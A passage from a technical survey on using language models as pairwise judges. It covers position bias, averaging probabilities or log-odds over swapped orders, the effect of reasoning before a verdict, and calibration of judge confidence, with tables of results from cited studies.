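For the flea pair, σ(d) is 0.625 and the last factor is 0.88, so the distance from one half shrinks from 0.125 to 0.110. The next table keeps d at 0.51 and varies the bias.

| Bias b | First summary leads | After the swap | Averaged probability | Written verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.670 | 0.577 | 0.624 | First summary wins |
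| 0.74 | 0.777 | 0.443 | 0.610 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.184 | 0.554 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.989 | 0.030 | 0.509 | Tie |

Averaging the log-odds avoids the shrinkage. The bias cancels, since ((d + b) + (d − b))/2 = d, so every row of the table would give log-odds of 0.51, or a probability of 0.625.

Both kinds of average always give the same winner. The average of two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when the first is larger than one minus the second, which is also exactly when the average of their log-odds is positive. This is true of any two readings, even if the model of the bias is wrong. The choice of average only affects the size of the preference, which matters for methods such as SCOPE that accept a verdict only when the averaged preference is clear enough.

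Small changes in a probability near 0 or 1 produce large changes in its log-odds. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, several times the size of d in the example. If an interface leaves out one of the labels and the researcher records its probability as zero, the log-odds are infinite. Averaging probabilities is safer in both cases.

For ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, averaging log-odds has a stronger theoretical basis than averaging probabilities. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged probabilities generally don't fit the model when there is any position bias, because averaging shrinks the margin more in close contests than in lopsided ones. They add that when the bias is small, the effect is close to a uniform rescaling, which would not change the ranking.

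Strong bias also makes a preference hard to detect when a researcher has to estimate the probabilities by sampling verdicts. For the last row of the table, if the researcher drew 20 samples in each order, almost all would be verdicts for the first position, and the average would be too noisy to distinguish 0.509 from 0.5.

There is some indirect evidence that averaged labels from a heavily biased judge are still useful. Lee and colleagues trained one summariser on labels from PaLM 2 XS, which chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, against 71% when the labels came from PaLM 2 L, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues did not test labels from a single order, so it is unclear how much averaging contributed to these results.

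### When the bias does not cancel

The derivation assumes that being shown first changes the judge's preference for either candidate by the same amount. This amount can vary between pairs, because each pair is judged in both orders. The derivation no longer holds if the amount depends on which of the two candidates is shown first.

Suppose the first flea summary gains 1.48 in log-odds from leading, perhaps because its opening sentence makes the other summary look repetitive, while the other gains nothing from leading. Suppose also that without any position effect the judge would slightly prefer the other summary, with log-odds of −0.23. The readings are then the same as before: −0.23 + 1.48 = 1.25 when the first summary leads, and −0.23 when the other does. Their average is still 0.51 in favour of the first summary, even though the judge's underlying preference is now for the other.

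If standing first adds b₁ to one candidate's log-odds and b₂ to the other's, the average of the log-odds from the two orders is off by (b₁ − b₂)/2. The two readings aren't enough to detect this error, because they depend on three unknowns: b₁, b₂ and the log-odds without any order effect. Comparing the judge's choices with human labels over many pairs can reveal the error, at least on average.

Averaging also helps little when the readings contain almost no information about the candidates, as with the small Qwen3 judges whose label probabilities mostly followed the order. The average of two such readings depends on whatever small difference is left.

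### Combining before or after choosing

To combine the two orders when a judge can also declare a tie, a researcher can either take the most probable verdict in each order and compare the two verdicts, or average the probability of each of the three options across the orders and take the most probable option.

Suppose the judge gives 0.60 to "first summary better", 0.10 to "tie" and 0.30 to "second summary better" in one order, and 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50 after the swap, with each summary keeping its original label. Taking the most likely option in each order produces opposite verdicts, which count as a tie. Averaging the probabilities before choosing gives 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, so the first summary wins.

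Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote a short explanation before each verdict. They also tried the probability-weighted mean, scoring the options 1, 0 and −1.

| Method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the top verdict, then combine | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Combine, then choose the top verdict | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
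| Take the mean, then combine | 73.2% | 0.207 | 78.2% | 0.144 |
| Combine, then take the mean | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |

Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner, instead of choosing a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts, raised accuracy on RewardBench by 16.4 points. The two methods give the same result when both orders favor the same output, so the gain comes from cases where the orders disagree. In those cases, combining the verdicts produces a tie, which scores half a point, while combining the probabilities can still pick the better output.

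The published figures are enough to work out how many ties there were. A tie adds 0.25 to the squared error and a wrong winner adds 1, so accuracy and error together determine how often each outcome occurred:

| Outcome on RewardBench | Choose, then combine | Combine, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner | 18% | 72% |
| Tie | 77% | 2% |
| Wrong winner | 5% | 26% |

With the explanation and the three-option scale, the judge's verdicts cancelled out on about three-quarters of the pairs. Combining first gave nearly all of these pairs a winner, and about 72% of the new winners were correct. A tie counts as half a point, so each new winner added 0.22 points on average. Over 76% of the pairs, that gives the 16.4-point gain, allowing for rounding. Settling the ties by coin flip would have left accuracy at 56.7%, so the gain comes from the strength of the two opposed preferences, which the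 written verdicts don't record.

The low score also understates how useful the first method is for some purposes. It named a winner on 23% of pairs and was right on 79% of those. A developer with plenty of data might keep those pairs and discard the rest.

The error column favours ties for a similar reason. Naming a winner that has a 72% chance of being right gives an expected squared error of 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 for a tie. Forcing a decision lowers the error only if more than 75% of the forced decisions are correct. The mean avoids this penalty because it keeps a weak preference weak, and it had the lowest error on both benchmarks.

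The size of the gain depends on the scale and the judge. With two options, and again with an explanation first, averaging the probabilities raised Llama-3.1-8B from 68.9% to 74.2% on RewardBench, about a third of the gain on the three-option scale. GPT-4o gained between 0.3 and 1.0 points on the three-option scale. By the same calculation, GPT-4o tied on only 7% or 8% of RewardBench pairs when it chose first, so there were few ties for the probabilities to resolve. A judge's flip rate on the pairs at hand is therefore a good indication of whether the probabilities are worth getting.

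### Estimating the bias itself

If a judge's bias is about the same on every pair, a researcher can estimate it once and subtract it, instead of cancelling it pair by pair. Liusie and colleagues did this in a 2023 study by adjusting the weights of the two labels until each position won half the time, as it should in a balanced set of comparisons. This is the same as moving the threshold for choosing the first candidate away from 0.5.

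In the model above, the adjustment subtracts a constant from every reading. If the rest of the data suggested a bias of 0.74, the first flea reading alone would give 1.25 − 0.74 = 0.51, and the second run would be unnecessary. The method relies on a fair assignment of candidates to positions. If the better system usually came first, the first position would win more than half the time even without bias, and the adjustment would remove some of the real difference in quality.

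Cai and colleagues estimate the bias and the candidates' strengths together. They fit a Bradley-Terry model with one extra number for each judge, which they add to the log-odds when a candidate comes first and subtract when it comes second. This doesn't require every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares three candidates in a circle:

| Comparison | Log-odds for the candidate placed first |
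|---|---|
| A before B | 1.24 |
| B before C | 1.04 |
| C before A | −0.06 |

The differences in strength around a circle add up to zero, so the total of 2.22 is three times the bias, which is again 0.74. Subtracting the bias from each result leaves A 0.50 ahead of B, and B 0.30 ahead of C. This method needs three runs instead of six, but it assumes that a single set of strengths fits the judge's preferences.

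Some common designs make position bias impossible to estimate. If a researcher compares each new system only with a fixed baseline and always puts the baseline first, a strong baseline and a strong bias towards the first position would produce the same data. Running even a few of the pairs in the other order lets the researcher tell the two apart.

To test their method, Cai and colleagues took five order-sensitive judges, kept every judgment in one order and only 5% of the swapped ones, and predicted held-out human choices. A fit that pooled the judgments regardless of order became markedly worse. The fits that included a bias term stayed stable on three test sets (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM), even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

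They also simulated judges whose bias varied from pair to pair, which breaks the assumption that each judge has a single fixed bias. As the standard deviation of the bias rose from 0 to 1 in log-odds, the rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than ignoring the order. The assumption is riskier for an individual pair, because a bias one unit above the judge's average would outweigh the preference in the flea example.

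Zhang and colleagues estimate the bias from written verdicts, so their method also works with models that don't return probabilities. They use the same plus-and-minus model, with an added term for ties. One pair of verdicts is weak evidence of the size of a bias, but many pairs together give a better estimate. Their estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 corresponds to a bias of about 4.7 in log-odds towards the second position. With a bias that large, a judge forced to choose between two equally good summaries would pick the second about 99% of the time.

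Such estimates can be too small. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues set one judge's bias to zero and another's to 2.0 on their scale. The method estimated 0.01 for the first but only 1.40 for the second. Its starting assumption that large biases are unlikely may have lowered the second estimate, and could have lowered the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 too.

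## Whether the judge should reason before it decides

The PaLM 2 judges whose verdicts changed with the order of the summaries had all written an explanation, called a rationale or chain of thought, before choosing. Writing one can help a judge account for something it would otherwise miss, but it also changes what the answer-token probabilities measure.

### Asking for a rationale first

Lee and colleagues get a rationale and a preference distribution in two steps. For the flea summaries, the steps would be:

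1. Replace the ending "Preferred Summary=" with a request to explain which summary is better, judged by the four criteria in the detailed preamble (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), followed by "Rationale:". Let the judge write up to 512 tokens with greedy decoding.
2. Join the original prompt, the rationale and the usual ending, "Preferred Summary=". Run the judge on the whole text and read the probabilities of "1" and "2".

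With this ending, no program has to search the rationale for a verdict. Judging each pair in both orders takes four runs. The rationales averaged 61 tokens, after a prompt of 830, and account for about an eighth of the $0.06 that Lee and colleagues estimate each label costs.

When the prompt included solved examples, each example had a rationale in a fixed form, with a score and a reason for each of the four criteria. Without examples, the judge's rationale had no fixed form and could start with the verdict, in which case the reasons came too late to affect it. For one post, by someone in a long-distance relationship whose girlfriend had not yet started college, the rationale began "Summary 2 is better." It then criticised the first summary for saying that the girlfriend had graduated, although that summary mentions her "lack of college graduation".

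### What the probability measures after a rationale

Without a rationale, the probability of "1" depends only on the prompt. In the two-step procedure, it also depends on the rationale the judge happened to write. The overall chance that the judge ends up choosing the first summary is

P("1") = Σ P(r) × P("1" after r)

where the sum covers every rationale r that the judge could write. The two-step procedure reads P("1" after r) for just one of them.

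Suppose the judge would begin its rationale with "Summary 1 is better" 60% of the time and "Summary 2 is better" 40% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the first opening. Once those words are in the prompt, the judge might give "1" a probability of 0.99, because "2" would contradict them. The 0.99 mostly shows that the answer matches the rationale, and it no longer reflects the 60–40 split.

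Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening. They measured it by the standard deviation of the judge's distribution over the two candidates, coded as 0 and 1. A judge that always gave its preferred candidate a probability of 99% would have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Judge | RewardBench, no rationale | RewardBench, rationale | MT-Bench, no rationale | MT-Bench, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
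| GPT-4o | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.186 |

Without a rationale, GPT-4o already put high probability on one option in most comparisons, and after a rationale it left almost none on the other. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities kept about two-thirds of their spread on RewardBench after a rationale, so its short explanations did not always determine the answer.

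Sharpening makes it harder to combine the readings from the two orders of a pair. Without a rationale, the first flea summary had probabilities of 0.777 and 0.443 in the two orders, which average to 0.610. If the judge instead wrote a rationale in favour of whichever summary came first, the readings might be 0.99 and 0.01, and their average of 0.50 would no longer show the slight preference for the first summary.

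Wang and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o on RewardBench show this. The average gap between a pair's two readings was about the same with a rationale (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the average squared gap was 0.083 with a rationale and only 0.037 without. Squaring leaves a gap of 1 unchanged and shrinks a gap of 0.3 to 0.09, so the average gap and the average squared gap are nearly equal only if almost every gap is close to 0 or 1. With a rationale, GPT-4o's preference reversed completely on roughly 8% of pairs and hardly changed on the rest. Without one, the gaps were smaller and more widely spread, and averaging the two readings can still find a winner in many such cases.

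### Evidence that reasoning helps

The first figure in each cell of the table is PaLM 2's agreement with humans without a rationale, and the second is its agreement after Lee and colleagues added one.

| Preamble | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
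| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

The rationale added 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task with the base preamble, but helped only on summaries with the detailed one. On summaries, the detailed preamble alone added 1.3 points and the rationale alone added 1.4, but together they added only 1.9. They probably help partly in the same way, since both direct the judge to specific criteria.

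On harmlessness, the rationale cancelled the benefit of the examples. The reversed question may be part of the reason, because a judge that has to pick the more harmful reply can easily start explaining which reply is better.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether such small gains matter for training. They trained one summariser on labels from the base preamble without a rationale and another on labels from the detailed preamble with one. Human evaluators preferred the second summariser's output 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. The preamble and the rationale changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The intermediate reward model trained on the labels with a rationale was nevertheless less accurate, matching 74.2% of held-out human choices against 77.9% for the other. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is an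 imperfect guide to how useful it will be.

Bai and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They tested models of different sizes on 438 pairs of replies that they had written and ranked themselves. Models could already choose the better reply in well over 90% of the 221 older pairs, so they added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, an evasive reply was worse than a harmless one that engaged with the question. Chain of thought significantly improved accuracy for the larger models. Each pair had an intended answer that a careful reader could work out, whereas the summary data contains individual raters' choices, some of which reasoning could not predict.

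Reasoning can also make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set. SAGE's main measure, instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is reversed.

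Feng and colleagues first asked the judges for a detailed explanation before the verdict, then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. Most judges were less consistent on both sets without the explanation. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's consistency was 52% worse, but a few of the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved.

Across 13 judges, instability had a correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. That correlation is across different models, so it doesn't prove that a single model becomes more accurate when an explanation makes it more consistent. Solved examples, for instance, made GPT-4 more consistent without bringing it noticeably closer to human votes.

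### When an immediate answer is better

The best-known result against reasoning comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that judges did better without chain of thought in 30 of 40 cases. The cases combine four judges, two formats (scoring the texts separately or together) and five test sets. The judges scored each text from 1 to 9 instead of naming a winner, and the researchers took the probability-weighted mean of the scores. One judge, Prometheus-2-7B, is fine-tuned for judging. For the three off-the-shelf judges, the count was 21 of 30, with one tie.

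Sharpening explains much of this. If a judge splits its probability between 6 and 7 for one text and between 7 and 8 for another, the mean scores can show which text it slightly prefers. After writing a rationale, it may put nearly all its probability on 7 for both texts, so the means no longer show that preference. When Llama-3.1-8B scored RewardBench texts separately, removing the rationale raised accuracy more with the mean (from 72.7% to 79.3%) than with the single most probable score (from 69.6% to 72.2%).

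The smaller judges gave the opposite result when they had to name the better text directly. The next table shows accuracy with two options, after averaging the probabilities over both orders.

| Judge | RewardBench, no rationale | RewardBench, rationale | MT-Bench, no rationale | MT-Bench, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
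| Mistral-7B | 59.1% | 63.9% | 65.5% | 73.5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is hard for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning through the comparison than it loses from the reduced spread in its token probabilities. The RewardBench results fit this explanation. A rationale raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% on mathematics and coding pairs, where the judge has to find an error, but lowered it from 93.0% to 90.5% on ordinary chat. GPT-4o was about as accurate on the mathematics and coding pairs without a rationale (93.6%) as with one (93.0%).

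Having a small judge score both texts in the same prompt recovers much of the benefit of reasoning without a written explanation. Llama-3.1-8B reached 76.8% on RewardBench and 81.2% on MT-Bench this way, better than when it wrote an explanation and named a winner. Wang and colleagues point out that scoring each text can serve as a reasoning step.

When GPT-4o wrote a rationale before judging MT-Bench pairs, its accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3%, but the mean squared error of its probabilities also rose, from 0.101 to 0.136. The error includes pairs on which the human raters were divided, which the accuracy leaves out. If the votes on a pair are evenly split, a judge that gives one output a probability of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a judge that gives it 0.78. A rationale can therefore help on clear pairs and still raise the overall error because of the disputed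 ones.

These results come from a single prompt for each format, which asked for only a short explanation. A better prompt or a longer analysis could have helped more, and Wang and colleagues did not try averaging over several rationales.

The judge can also reason about the question before it compares any answers. Feng and colleagues asked judges to write a rubric once for each question and then apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced instability by 16.1%, which suggests that judges had been changing their criteria from pair to pair. A rubric doesn't name a winner, so probabilities read after it should be more spread out than those read after a rationale. The experiment did not test this because it used written verdicts.

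### Averaging over several rationales

If one rationale hides the judge's doubt, sampling several and averaging the resulting preference distributions should bring some of it back. This is a version of self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of thought and combines their answers. Bai and colleagues sampled five rationales per pair and found a small further gain in accuracy. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 for each order and found a loss at every temperature they tried:

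| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

All four averages are also below the 77.4% that the detailed preamble reached without a rationale. Using four rationales instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 points.

Lee and colleagues read the rationales and found no common pattern to explain the loss. They hypothesize that sampling produces worse rationales than greedy decoding. In one example, two summaries described a post about adopted kittens with a parasite, and only the first named the disease, Giardia. When sampling at a temperature of 1.0, the judge praised the second summary for including the diagnosis.

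Four and 16 samples performed the same, which supports this hypothesis. If the sampled rationales had been good on average but varied a lot, 16 should have done better than four, because averaging removes independent errors. For example, if each rationale independently had a 70% chance of leading to the right summary, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But rationales for the same pair come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes. If 60% of them support the wrong summary, a majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of a hundred will almost always be wrong.

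The two studies also differ in ways that make their results hard to compare:

- Lee and colleagues compared the sampled rationales with a greedy one, so their result combines the effect of averaging with the effect of a higher temperature. A single sampled rationale at each temperature would have separated the two.
- The tests had different kinds of answers. Several attempts are more useful when there is an intended answer to find, as in Bai and colleagues' pairs, than when the label records one rater's preference.
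- Bai and colleagues had only 438 pairs. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 2 points, so a small gain could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues had several thousand pairs, and a fall of 5 points is far too large for that.

Averaging over several rationales can still be useful for measuring how much the judge's preference varies between them. Bai and colleagues found the probabilities after a chain of thought so extreme that they clamped them to a narrower range before training on them. Averaging makes the probabilities less extreme only on pairs where the rationales lead to different preferences, whereas clamping also weakens preferences that should be strong.

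### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason through a problem at length before they reply. These models do so without being asked for a rationale, and they can check a calculation or revise a conclusion along the way.

The Qwen3 family allows a direct comparison because users can switch reasoning on or off in the same model. Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points, with a better ratio of accuracy to cost than adding examples, rubrics or reference answers. Reasoning also raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% in a test of verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers.

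*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judging with and without reasoning on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It compares the gain in accuracy with the number of extra tokens. Larger models had less to gain because they were already right more often without reasoning. If this trend continues, a frontier model will gain little on easy pairs, and it makes sense to use reasoning only for pairs where an immediate answer is likely to be wrong.

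Reasoning models still have position bias. The next table shows the share of pairs in Feng and colleagues' results for which the verdict changed with the order of the outputs. The judges that were not trained to reason wrote an explanation before their verdict, so the table compares trained reasoning with reasoning on request.

| Judge | Trained to reason | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
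| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 15.7% | 46.7% |
| Human raters | – | 14.5% | 33.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the closest comparison because they share a base model. R1, the reasoning model, was more consistent on both sets, but on the hard set it was no more consistent than Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model that only wrote an explanation. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions from each set. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between raters as well as any effect of order.

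Feng and colleagues also ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort made the model more consistent, but they describe the improvement as minor. Researchers should therefore keep judging each pair in both orders, even with a model that reasons at length.

### Reading confidence from a reasoning judge

A longer chain of thought could make sharpening worse, since the model has usually reached its conclusion well before the answer token. Welch, Konuk and Smith tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, the model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but the correct answer was 2. As its reasoning moved towards the wrong answer, its confidence rose above the level it had without reasoning.

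Welch and colleagues compared ways of ranking answers from most to least trustworthy. Without reasoning, the answer-token probabilities were often the best. With reasoning, these probabilities were worse at separating wrong answers from right ones, even where accuracy improved. The decline was larger for a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than for the ordinary version with a chain-of-thought prompt. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable way to rank answers and often became a better one. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length doesn't explain the overconfidence seen with reasoning.

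None of these tests involved a judge comparing two outputs. A question about an image usually has a correct answer, and part of the uncertainty comes from visual perception. The mechanism should still apply to judges, because a judge's rationale commits it to a candidate in the same way. Radharapu and colleagues have already used agreement among repeated verdicts as a confidence score for judges that reason first.

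The choice between token probabilities and sampled verdicts matters less when the judge reasons before it decides. When each rationale pushes the probability close to 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities over ten rationales gives almost the same result as counting the ten verdicts. A researcher who uses GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return probabilities, therefore loses little by sampling verdicts.

Asking a reasoning model how sure it is takes less compute than sampling, but its stated confidence is unreliable. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on factual, scientific and mathematical questions, but not on judging. The models often stated a confidence above 85% even when wrong, and they became more overconfident as they reasoned longer. Asking a model to look for flaws in the earlier reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1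 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Sampling can also make a judge look certain when it is wrong, because all ten verdicts will agree if the judge makes the same mistake in every rationale. With an open-weight judge, a researcher can compare verdict agreement with token probability on pairs with human labels, because each sampled rationale provides both a verdict and a token probability.

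## Whether the probabilities say how sure the judge should be

Discrimination is whether the judge is right more often when its probabilities are higher. Calibration is whether its probabilities match how often it is right, so that verdicts given a probability of 78% are right 78% of the time. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs and get 80 right. Judge A gives its choice a probability of 0.99 on 50 pairs and gets 48 of them right. It gives its choice a probability of 0.90 on the other 50 and gets 32 right. Judge B gives its choice a probability of 0.80 on every pair.

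| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.145 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Brier score after correcting the numbers | 0.134 | 0.160 |

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A researcher with labelled pairs can correct Judge A's overconfidence by replacing its 0.99 with 0.96 and its 0.90 with 0.64, and Judge A then beats Judge B. Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but a researcher can't use its probabilities to decide which verdicts to check.

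If a threshold for accepting verdicts is set using labelled pairs, the probabilities only need to tend to be higher for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. Soft labels and Bradley-Terry fits use the probability values themselves, so calibration matters there too.

### Before and after preference training

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, which gave them a reason to train on those probabilities. For most of that work, the judge was a pretrained model. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people like, which doesn't push the probabilities to match those frequencies.

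OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions of 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after training with human feedback. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also reports that a model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated. Dividing its log-probabilities by 2.5 fixed most of the problem, so the training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme. Neither test involved comparing two outputs, so the effect on a pairwise judge could be larger or smaller.

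### The mean against the most probable verdict

If the probabilities are informative, using them should beat keeping only the most probable answer. Wang and colleagues' count of 92 wins in 120 cases for the probability-weighted mean pools three formats, with 40 cases each: four judges, with and without a rationale, on five test sets. Their published accuracies give these counts:

| Format | Cases in which the mean was more accurate |
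|---|---|
| Score each text in a separate prompt | 33 of 40 |
| Score both texts in one prompt | 27 of 40 |
| Name the better text | 28 of 40 |

The counts add up to 88, with two more cases tied, which is slightly below the reported total. Excluding the fine-tuned judge Prometheus-2-7B, the mean was ahead in 22 of the 30 cases where judges named the better text.

The advantage is clearest when the judge scores each text separately, because the most probable scores for the two texts are often equal. On a nine-point scale without a rationale, GPT-4o gave both RewardBench texts the same score on 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%. On those tied pairs, the mean score picked the better text 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the other pairs, the mean and the most probable score were about equally accurate.

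When the judge names the better text, the mean can change the result only on pairs where the verdicts from the two orders conflict. It helps on those pairs if the judge leans towards the better text. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, small judges often lean towards the worse answer because of its style. With a rationale, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the hard chat pairs fell from 51.0% to 39.3% when the mean replaced the written verdict. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on hard chat accounted for four of the eight cases in which the mean did not help an off-the-shelf judge name the better text.

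The mean did well more consistently on squared error. The table shows results for judges that named the better text, with a tie option and no rationale.

| Judge | RewardBench, written verdict | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, written verdict | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.279 | 0.240 | 0.176 | 0.155 |

After a rationale, which narrows the distribution, GPT-4o's advantage from the mean shrank to 0.001 on RewardBench and 0.007 on MT-Bench.

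A judge that gave 50% for every RewardBench pair would have an error of 0.25. Llama-3.1-8B's written verdicts did worse than that, and its mean did only slightly better. A stricter comparison is with a judge that gets the same pairs right but gives every choice the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy. With two options and no rationale, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs. A constant 0.905 would have an error of 0.086, and GPT-4o's actual error was 0.077, so the variation in its probabilities was useful. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 68.6% of pairs, which gives an error of 0.215 for a constant. Its actual error was 0.214, so bad scaling cancelled nearly all of any benefit from varying its probabilities between pairs.

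A judge should also be less sure when people disagree. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes, Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the spread of the votes and the spread of the judge's distribution. When GPT-4o was asked to name the better text, the correlation was 0.27 without a rationale and 0.19 with one, so its uncertainty is a weak sign that people would disagree. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was close to zero in both cases.

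### Four measures of confidence

Badshah and colleagues tested calibration and discrimination separately. Their judges were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-70B. From each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, they drew 2,000 pairs on which the humans had not declared a tie. None of the judges reasoned first. The study compares four measures of confidence:

- The one-order probability is the probability of the chosen label in a single run.
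- Stated confidence is a number from 0 ("total guess") to 1 ("absolute certainty") that the judge writes with its verdict.
- Agreement across orders depends only on whether the same candidate wins after a swap.
- The order-averaged probability is the average of the two readings, which the SCOPE system then converts into entropy.

Entropy ranks the verdicts in the same order as the averaged probability of the winner. Entropy isn't a probability, so the researchers used the averaged probability for calibration.

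The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, followed by averages over all four judges and three benchmarks.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error | Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC | Average calibration error | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-order probability | 0.239 | 0.658 | 0.181 | 0.725 |
| Stated confidence | 0.146 | 0.497 | 0.129 | 0.480 |
| Agreement across orders | 0.193 | 0.656 | 0.153 | 0.703 |
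| Order-averaged probability | 0.143 | 0.685 | 0.129 | 0.750 |

The one-order probabilities were far too high. Qwen2.5-7B assigned at least 90% to its choice on about 91% of the MT-Bench pairs, and a quarter of those choices were wrong. It was right on 73.1% of all pairs and had a calibration error of 0.239. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the average probability it assigned to its choice was about 0.97.

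By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence was about 0.88 on each of the three benchmarks. Together with an AUROC near 0.5, this means the model behaved much like Judge B in the example, with a constant confidence that was somewhat too high.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders improved AUROC in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. The gain was 0.05 to 0.07 for Qwen2.5-14B but at most 0.01 for Llama-3.1-70B. Averaging also reduced overconfidence, but it can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong in both orders. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the averaged probability in 7 of the 12 combinations, although Badshah and colleagues describe the averaged probability as better calibrated in most of them. The averaged probability has a clear advantage in discrimination.

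That advantage shrinks when the judge lacks the knowledge to tell which answer is correct. If a model misses an error in a proof, for example, that error doesn't lower its confidence in its verdict. On JudgeBench, the two smaller Qwen models were right on about 60% of pairs, and the averaged probability had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.60.

The researchers also sampled five verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 and used the size of the majority as confidence. For the two smaller Qwen models, the AUROC of this measure was no better than chance in five of six tests, partly because the majority can only be three, four or five out of five. The same method reportedly raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench from 73.8% to 84.3%. This is hard to explain, because the majority of samples drawn from the same token probabilities should usually match the greedy verdict, so both results need repeating. Neither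 result rules out sampling for judges that reason before giving a verdict.

### Asking for a probability instead

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies how to choose the best of several answers to a prompt. Part of it tests confidence on 490 pairs, comparing reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" with asking the judge directly for the probability that A is better. The results seem to favour asking directly. The next table groups the pairs by the probability each method gave to A and shows how often A won.

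| Probability range | Stated, average | A won | From tokens, average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
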